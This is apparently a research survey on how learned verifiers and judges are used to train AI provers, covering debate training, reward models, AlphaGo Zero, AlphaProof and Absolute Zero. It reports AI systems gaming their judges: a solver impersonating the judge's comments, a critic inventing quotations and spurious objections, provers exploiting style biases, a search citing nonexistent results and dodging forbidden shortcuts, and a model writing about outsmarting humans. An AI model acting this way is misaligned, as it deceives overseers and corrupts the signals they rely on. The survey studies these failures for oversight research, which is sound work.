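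A judge can also face a single prover that is trying to deceive it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the correct answers to hard science questions but was told to argue for wrong ones. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 9.1% when the researchers told the prover that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference may be due to chance. In both cases, the prover was following a prompt and had not been trained against this verifier.

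### Training against a weak judge

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an attack on several verifiers that scored computer programs. At each of 250 steps, a search tried 16 changes to a program and kept the one with the highest score. Against a sound verifier, the search produced better programs, with a true quality of 0.869. A frozen learned verifier stopped being useful after about 15 steps. The search then got stuck on programs that the verifier overrated, and their true quality stayed at 0.178. With a verifier that received fresh corrections each round, true quality was higher, at 0.297, but the verifier began to underrate the attacker's programs.

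Adding an opponent is another possible defence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The training used no known answers, except in a comparison run where an answer checker replaced the judge. The judge was slightly better at the problems than the model at the start, but the model soon overtook it.

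When training involved only the judge and a solver called Alice, Alice's reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell. Alice learned to insert comments that looked as if they came from the judge. About 90% of the solutions contained these impersonations by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

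In the debate version, a critic, Bob, saw Alice's solution and argued that it was wrong, and his reward was whatever share of the judge's votes Alice failed to win. The same model played both roles. This kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer:

| Training | Best share of correct answers | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and judge | 72.6% | Declined |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% | Stayed near its best |
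| Solver and answer checker | 77.3% | – |

The higher peak closed about 45% of the gap to the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

Debate worked only because the researchers limited how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew long and he won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will, by default, learn to exploit the judge if there are no such restrictions. In a concurrent experiment they discuss, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

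Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect. Some versions of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got no reward for doing so and ended up looking for faults anyway. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she also soon learned in training to ignore this and solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob now invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted his claims. Letting Alice reply restored the number of correct answers almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. Her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations, but the judge gave more weight to the mathematical details.

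In a final experiment, the researchers used known answers to train Bob alone. He learned to tell Alice's correct solutions from her incorrect ones fairly well. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

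## Is a learned verifier a hidden model of human judgement?

When there is no answer key, people can rate solutions and a network can learn to predict their ratings. Suppose 70% of raters would accept a certain kind of wrong solution because it looks neat. A verifier that predicts ratings perfectly gives such solutions a score of 0.7. A prover trained against this verifier gains as much from neatness as it would if the raters scored its solutions themselves.

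With enough data, a verifier trained on ratings generally approaches R(x), the probability that a rater accepts text x, while one trained on correctness labels approaches T(x), the probability that x is correct. R and T differ wherever people tend to make mistakes, and a prover rewarded by R benefits from finding those mistakes. A verifier trained on ratings is therefore a human model, and it gives the prover the incentive that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

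The first debate paper included a verifier trained to predict human judgements. Irving and colleagues expected judging a debate to be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be less capable than the debaters and therefore learn from less data. They suggested testing the predictor by showing it and a person the same debate and comparing their judgements. But a predictor that always agreed with the person would also make all of the person's mistakes.

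### What each kind of label carries over

How far the argument applies to a verifier depends largely on who or what produced its labels:

| Source of the labels | Human judgement that the verifier absorbs |
|---|---|
| A program | The choice of problems, and the answer key or formal rules |
| Experts' marks on whole proofs | What experts accept as rigorous and clear, and the errors they miss |
| People's marks on single steps | The same, plus what people consider a sensible next step |
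| General preference ratings | Tastes in length, layout and tone, mixed with views on correctness |
| None: a language model with a prompt | Whatever its earlier training left in it, and the wording of the prompt |

The best-known human labels of individual steps come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and used it to train a process reward model, a learned verifier that scores each step. People labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. A valid step could be labelled neutral because it was a poor suggestion or subtly misleading, so the labels reflect what people consider a good step as well as whether they think it is logically correct.

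In this study, the researchers trained small verifiers on identical solutions and changed only the labels. To save human time, they used their large process reward model, itself trained on people's marks, to label the steps. Its labels produced better verifiers than labels computed by checking final answers, even when the model gave only one verdict per solution. This is because an answer check counts a solution as correct when faulty reasoning happens to end in the right number.

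Programs can also label single steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds chains of reasoning from symbolic facts and rules, so each label records whether a step is valid given the steps before it. Another method continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the continuations succeed. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this method, and its researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46.

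A developer can also have a language model write the labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this to train a verifier for systems that search for information. Researchers labelled 50 runs themselves and agreed with the model's labels on 84% of steps. The verifier then learns the labelling model's judgement, including whatever that model learned from people.

### Labels from Lean

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used the proof checker Lean to label proofs written in ordinary prose:

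1. A language model proves a theorem in numbered steps, writing each step both as a sentence and as Lean code. It never sees Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the code in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second language model decides whether the failure was a mathematical error or only a problem with the code. The researchers keep a failed proof only if the error was mathematical.
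4. The verifier trains on the sentences and labels, without the code.

This gave 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs without any human marking. The researchers then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same way, one on these labels and one on PRM800K. Each of the five tests has its own measure, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
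|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

A verifier can evidently learn a great deal without human labels. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two copies also learned from different texts. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a final answer, while the Lean set contains proofs by much newer models. The first test also comes from the same process as the Lean training data. The Lean labels are stricter than those in ProcessBench, the only test where human labels did better. ProcessBench counts a true step with a missing justification as an error only if the omission makes the solution invalid.

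The Lean labels also depend on the language model that decides which failures count. To check its decisions, Claude Opus 5 read 30 rejected steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, without seeing the labels. It judged 13 of the 30 steps in each class to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these were correct steps whose Lean code had failed for formal reasons.

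### What rated verifiers reward

Developers usually train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on people's general preference ratings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how such models' preferences differ from their raters'. They used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, heavier with jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. On average, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases.

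The reward models shared some biases with the people in the test, such as a preference for lists. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had a list. The reward models also favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. The language-model judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. These verifiers are therefore distorted models of their raters, and a prover trained against one would learn some habits that people like and others that only the verifier rewards.

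The bias towards length, often treated as universal, varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and measured how much five language models favoured the longer version, with zero meaning no preference:

| Judge | Preference for padded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

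When the longer answer was also more complete, all five usually preferred it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that one of four judges, a reward model, had no length bias. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such quirks, which is a weakness of the test that Irving and colleagues proposed.

Other biases resemble human ones more closely. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that fake references and rich formatting sway both language-model judges and people. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added flattery, appeals to authority and other classic persuasion techniques to incorrect mathematics solutions. All 14 language models they tested were susceptible. Scores rose by up to 8%, though most increases were smaller. The study had no human graders for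 comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have been swayed as much.

Some machine judges make mistakes that a person with an answer key would be unlikely to make. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some judges often accepted empty phrases as correct answers, even when given the right answer, while others rarely did.

A model trained against a process reward model can learn to exploit both kinds of weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rewording or padding a solution barely changed its score from two such verifiers. But when they trained a small model only to raise the score, the score passed 0.9 while the model solved fewer than 4% of the competition problems. About 43% of the gain came from style. The model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning for one verifier, which might impress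 a person too, and to write almost nothing for the other, so that it made no errors. The verifier that rewarded elaborate reasoning was meant to estimate a solution's chance of success, not people's opinion of it, so an objective target alone doesn't prevent this weakness.

### Errors that judge and prover share

A prover can also win without learning anything about the judge, if both make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models err alike beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. In its simplest form, the measure is

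κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version of κ also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer.

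Nine language models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for example, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made errors more similar to each other's. The link between similarity and higher scores is a correlation, and the study doesn't show whether one caused the other.

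More recent models also make many of the same errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and three recent Claude models to mark 200 proofs step by step, and all four mislabelled the same 26. If the models had erred independently at their average error rates, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would have been less than one. The models may share blind spots, some proofs may be hard for any reader, or some of the labels may be wrong.

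### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier on experts' scores and then trained a prover against the verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly shown, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof. Because clarity affected the score, the verifier had to learn what experts find clear.

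The verifier writes a review that lists a proof's faults and ends with a score, s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the review follows the required format. A verifier that gives a bad proof the right score can therefore earn the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts mark the reviews too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these marks. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a review with the right score but invented faults could receive a reward of zero. The meta-verifier's average mark for reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise that mark, so the rise is weak evidence that experts would have found the reviews better.

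The prover writes a proof and a review of its own proof. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how closely the prover's own score matches the verifier's and on the quality of its review. The highest possible rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
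| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the verifier finds a flaw, the prover gets a higher reward for admitting it. But if the verifier misses a flaw and gives a wrong proof a score of 1, the prover gets the full reward for calling the proof perfect.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to find, and the company automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and further checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. If enough confirmed reviews agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it received 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The labels came from a model of expert judgement rather than a comparison with known answers, so a kind of error that experts habitually overlook could pass every check.

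Experts rated the final proofs highly. After a long search in which the model repeatedly reviewed and revised its work, they credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own reviews. At this level, the verifier's approval was a good guide to the experts' approval. These results can't show errors that both the verifier and the experts would miss, but such errors are less likely in competition problems, which have known solutions, than in new research.

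Shared errors between the prover and verifier are a particular risk in this design, because the prover started each round from the verifier's weights and, from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both roles.

### Can computed labels correct a verifier?

The main reply to the argument is that computed labels move a verifier away from human judgement wherever that judgement is wrong. Suppose 70% of raters accept a neat but wrong solution. If a program labels such solutions wrong, training on them pushes the verifier's score for them towards zero. If the labels come from the raters instead, more data brings the score closer to 0.7.

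Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. To 160,000 ordinary training examples, they added 20,000 opening sentences without a solution, all automatically labelled wrong. The two judges trained on this mixture rarely accepted the empty phrases used in the tests, which had not appeared among the added examples. The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes another use of computed signals, in a method called PURE. Mixing a small share of automatically checkable reward with the process reward model's scores discouraged the solver from exploiting those scores.

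But labels correct a verifier only on the kinds of solution in its training data, and a prover can search for others. The verdict on an unfamiliar solution depends on how the verifier generalises, which may depend on its pretraining on human text. If so, computed labels wouldn't completely remove the model of human judgement.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that a reward model can keep biases from the language model it was built on. They trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, on the same preference data with identical settings. They had the reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and those based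 on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The language models already showed the same difference before any training on preferences.

With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a model based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000. The evidence supports the rejoinder only in part, because these reward models learned from preferences and the test concerned values, not correctness. It also shows that pretraining has a lasting effect, but not that the effect resembles human judgement, since two models trained on human text disagreed with each other.

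### Experiments that could separate the two

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same solutions and change only the labels. Researchers could take solutions with known answers and have several people rate each one, then train one copy on the ratings and the other on labels computed from the known answers. The useful test cases are wrong solutions that most people accept and right ones that most people reject. If the copy trained on computed labels judges these correctly, including kinds missing from its training data, the labels matter more than the pretraining.

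Researchers could measure what pretraining contributes by training a third verifier from random weights on computed labels alone. They could then compare each verifier's mistakes with people's, using the measure of shared error from Goel and colleagues. If the verifier pretrained on human text shared more mistakes with people on equally difficult problems, pretraining would be the likely source. The third verifier couldn't read ordinary prose, so the problems would have to use a simple notation that the raters could also learn.

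A verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so the tests should also require it to name the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with errors that experts have marked or described. One set contains arguments that reach the right verdict on whether a program is correct but misidentify its errors. A verifier that has learned only what a convincing criticism looks like would probably accept many of these arguments.

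The remaining test is to train one prover against each verifier, then show people who had no part in the training the wrong solutions that each verifier accepts. If wrong solutions from the prover whose verifier learned from computed labels fool these readers as often as those from the prover whose verifier learned from ratings, changing the labels has not made the prover less persuasive to people. The pilot by Kirchner and colleagues gave some sign of such an effect, but fatigue could also explain it. A new study could rule out fatigue by showing solutions from all rounds in random order.

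## What do models learn when they train against fixed rules alone?

A verifier that started from random weights and learned only from computed labels would not depend on human ratings or human text. DeepMind trained a Go player, AlphaGo Zero, in this way in 2017. It used no human games and learned by playing against itself, with the rules of Go as its judge. Researchers have since applied the method to mathematics and programming, where Lean or Python supplies the rules, but they start with language models already trained on a great deal of human writing.

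### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a board position. It outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates who will win.
2. A tree search, guided by the network, explores what could follow. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, and the number of times it visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.
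3. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then give the score, and z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training brings p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network guides the search in the next games.

In each simulation, the search follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with a probability of 50% and nine earlier visits gets a bonus proportional to 0.05, while an untried move with a probability of 20% gets a bonus four times as large. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates highly but turns to others if the first ones lead to bad positions.

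Suppose the network gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 400, 1,040 and 160 times. The search probabilities are then 25%, 65% and 10%. Training minimises the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term is 1.12, and would fall to 0.86 if p matched π exactly. Nobody has to know whether the second move really was the best. The network learns that a longer look favoured it, and the results of many games correct the values on which the search relies. (The rules don't quite decide every game, because a player resigns when the search rates its position below a threshold.)

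Silver and colleagues trained the system twice:

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The second result is more informative because AlphaGo Master used almost the same algorithm and network but also learned from human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then applied AlphaZero, a similar but fully generic version, to chess and shogi as well as Go.

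Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero played better and was beating it within 24 hours of training.

What AlphaGo Zero learned partly overlapped with what people know about Go. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variants that nobody had known. It understood ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, only late in training. AlphaGo Zero had no people to model, and it shared sequences with professionals because those sequences are good Go. A system can therefore share knowledge with people without modelling them.

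### Amplification and distillation

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced the system of the same name on 18 October 2017. The next day, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) described it as a small working example of a strategy for making AI safe.

In Christiano's reading, the search amplifies the network, because it calls the network many times to reach a better decision than one call would. Training the network to imitate the search is called distillation, because it packs the results of a slow process into a fast one. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

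Through distillation, AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play at a high level without looking ahead, but search still made it much stronger. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. With its own search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

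Christiano was interested in how repeated amplification affects a system's goals. Searching for the best way to reach a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with what people want, but thinking longer about a question or splitting it into parts might. If each round of amplification preserved alignment, many rounds could produce a system that was powerful and aligned.

A comment under the post points out that every game of Go has a real winner, even if both sides play badly or at random, and this keeps the network's estimates tied to real results. Amplification has no such result, because only the overseer's way of splitting questions and combining answers defines a good answer.

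The experiments by Christiano and colleagues tested whether training could work without such a score. A hand-coded program took the place of the human overseer, H, and the system in training, X, had to learn five tasks:

| Task | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of a shuffle | Ask about half as many repeats, twice | 7,000 |
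| Evaluate a variable defined by other variables | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Replace the first wildcard by 0, then by 1 | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Take the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

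Suppose a shuffle moves the item in place 1 to place 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the question is where an item that starts in place 1 ends up after four shuffles. H asks X where two shuffles take an item from place 1, and X answers 2. H then asks the same about place 2, and X answers 3. H gives 3 as the final answer, and X trains to give that answer directly. H never checks whether 3 is correct. The only facts H can rely on are the answers to a few basic questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item.

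Without a score, errors can build up. H needs two of X's answers about two shuffles to answer a question about four, so if X is right 98% of the time, H will be right only about 96% of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed a slight drop in accuracy of this kind at each level, and a further drop when X imitated H's answers. X still learned all five tasks. TheSIZE of the problems grew from 8 to 64 as X's accuracy allowed. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on known answers.

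A program could serve as H here because someone could write down how to split each question and combine the answers. For a question such as which of two transit systems a city should build, combining the answers involves value judgements, which X is supposed to learn from H along with the facts. X had no value judgements to learn from the program.

### AlphaProof

Lean checks mathematical proofs by fixed rules, much as fixed rules determine the final score in Go. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next tactics in a proof and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean.

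AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so it learns to look for short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts. AlphaProof therefore loses four points if it splits a goal into two parts that need four tactics each, but seven if the parts need one and seven, even though both proofs use eight tactics. This rule encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

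A prover such as AlphaProof needs many different statements to practise on, and people have written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into around 80 million Lean statements. Many problems had several translations, and not all were faithful. These errors hardly matter for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can prove or disprove, and Lean checks the proof just as reliably.

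For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is working on the answer. A language model generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on these, sometimes for days. The table shows how the share of solved problems rises with computing time on Google's TPU chips:

| Average computing time per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
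|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the Olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in computing time added between four and five percentage points, and the gains hadn't levelled off by 500 chip-days. Results also varied widely by subject. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

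At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days.

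### From trained provers to general models

By 2026, other Lean systems had caught up. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. DeepMind had moved on to research problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) combined AlphaProof with the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and an evolutionary search. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

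Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a basic version with almost everything removed, in which Gemini writes a proof in Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. It solved the same nine problems, but the hardest ones cost more than they had with the full system. This doesn't show that the two versions are equally capable, because the test used only problems that the full system had already solved. Still, the researchers see a shift from specially trained provers to simple loops around general models.

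The full system has a learned judge as well as an exact one. Lean checks only whether a proof is complete, so all unfinished drafts fail alike, and an evolutionary search has no basis for choosing which to build on. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper Gemini model rank the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The ranking can't get a false theorem accepted, but it affects which ideas survive. Among the failed attempts, some of the highest-ranked drafts had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The system kept doing this even when its instructions forbade it. Others relied on nonexistent results that the system attributed to the mathematical literature. Both kinds of draft look like progress to a reader, which may be why they ranked highly.

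DeepMind has since applied the method to software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions.

### A model that sets its own puzzles

People wrote the problems that AlphaProof practised on. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a language model invent its own. The model is both the proposer, which writes programming puzzles, and the solver, which works on them. A program that runs Python code checks the puzzles and the solutions. It accepts a puzzle only if the code runs, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice.

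Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which the solver has to work out. Take a program that counts how many steps a number needs to reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. From 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the output is 8. This program can give three kinds of puzzle:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 6, and has to predict the output.
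- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 8, and has to find an input. The answer 6 is correct, but so are 40, 42 and 256, because the judge runs the program on the solver's answer and compares the outputs.
- **Induction.** The solver sees a short description and some examples, such as 6 giving 8 and 16 giving 4, and has to write the program. The judge tests it on examples that the solver hasn't seen, such as 7 giving 16.

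The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If all attempts fail, the proposer's reward is 0 instead.

Suppose the solver tries the deduction puzzle eight times and gets it right twice. Then r is 0.25, and the proposer earns 0.75. It would earn more, 0.875, if only one attempt succeeded, but a puzzle that hard would often defeat all eight attempts and earn nothing. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability q, the proposer's average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ. For eight attempts, this gives:

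| Chance of success per attempt | Average reward for the proposer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer gets the highest reward for puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, such puzzles become easier and bring less reward, so the proposer has to write harder ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained several small models in this way, starting from a single trivial program that returns its input. They then tested the models on standard programming and mathematics problems:

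| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practiced only on programs. Its overall score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. That lead came from programming, and three of the models trained on human-selected mathematics problems did better in mathematics.

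Most of the method's gain came from practising on puzzles with checked answers. In a test with the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions, the score still reached 45.4, so training the proposer to choose puzzles well added only 1.4 points.

Whether such gains level off seems to depend on the model's size. On puzzles like those it had trained on, the smallest Qwen model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. It isn't known how much further they could have improved. The proposer's own ability limits which puzzles it can write, and a solver learns little from a puzzle it never solves, so a model might run out of useful puzzles while it still has much to learn.

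### What the models bring with them

The Llama model also produced some reasoning that alarmed the researchers, including a statement that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that a system still requires human oversight even if it needs no problems written by humans.

Part of the sentence fits the game, since the proposer gets the most reward for puzzles that another copy of the model usually fails to solve. But the game contains no humans, Python can't reward contempt for them, and nothing else in the training mentions them, so the idea most likely came from the text Llama was trained on beforehand. The passages show that training against an exact checker can leave such material in place, because the checker tests only the answer, but a few strange passages don't show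 that the model had a plan.

The systems differ widely in how much they take from people before and during training:

| System | Starting point | Source of the problems | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | The empty board | The rules of Go |
| AlphaProof | Code and mathematical text, then human proofs in Lean | Problems written by people, translated by a language model | Lean |
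| Absolute Zero | A language model trained on human text and code | The model itself | Python |
| The full system of Tsoukalas and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro and AlphaProof | Open problems, mostly posed by people | Lean, with a language model ranking drafts |

AlphaProof's first training stage used about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and its second used about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues call the first stage an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller set of formal proofs. The number of possible moves helps to explain why. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points or passes, so even random play produces complete games with a winner. A Lean tactic is a line of text, and random text would almost never prove anything, so a network with random weights would hardly ever earn a reward.

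The results of Absolute Zero also depend on the model's earlier training. With the same method and the same judge, the largest Qwen model gained 13.2 points and the Llama model 3.2. Of two Qwen models of equal size, the one specialised in programming started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Size and judge were the same for both, so the difference came from their earlier training.

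It is therefore hard to tell which of these language models' abilities came from training against the rules and which they already had. All of AlphaGo Zero's knowledge of Go came from playing the game. But when a language model gets better at mathematics by solving programming puzzles, it may be learning new methods or making better use of methods in its earlier training data.

### Can people still follow the reasoning?

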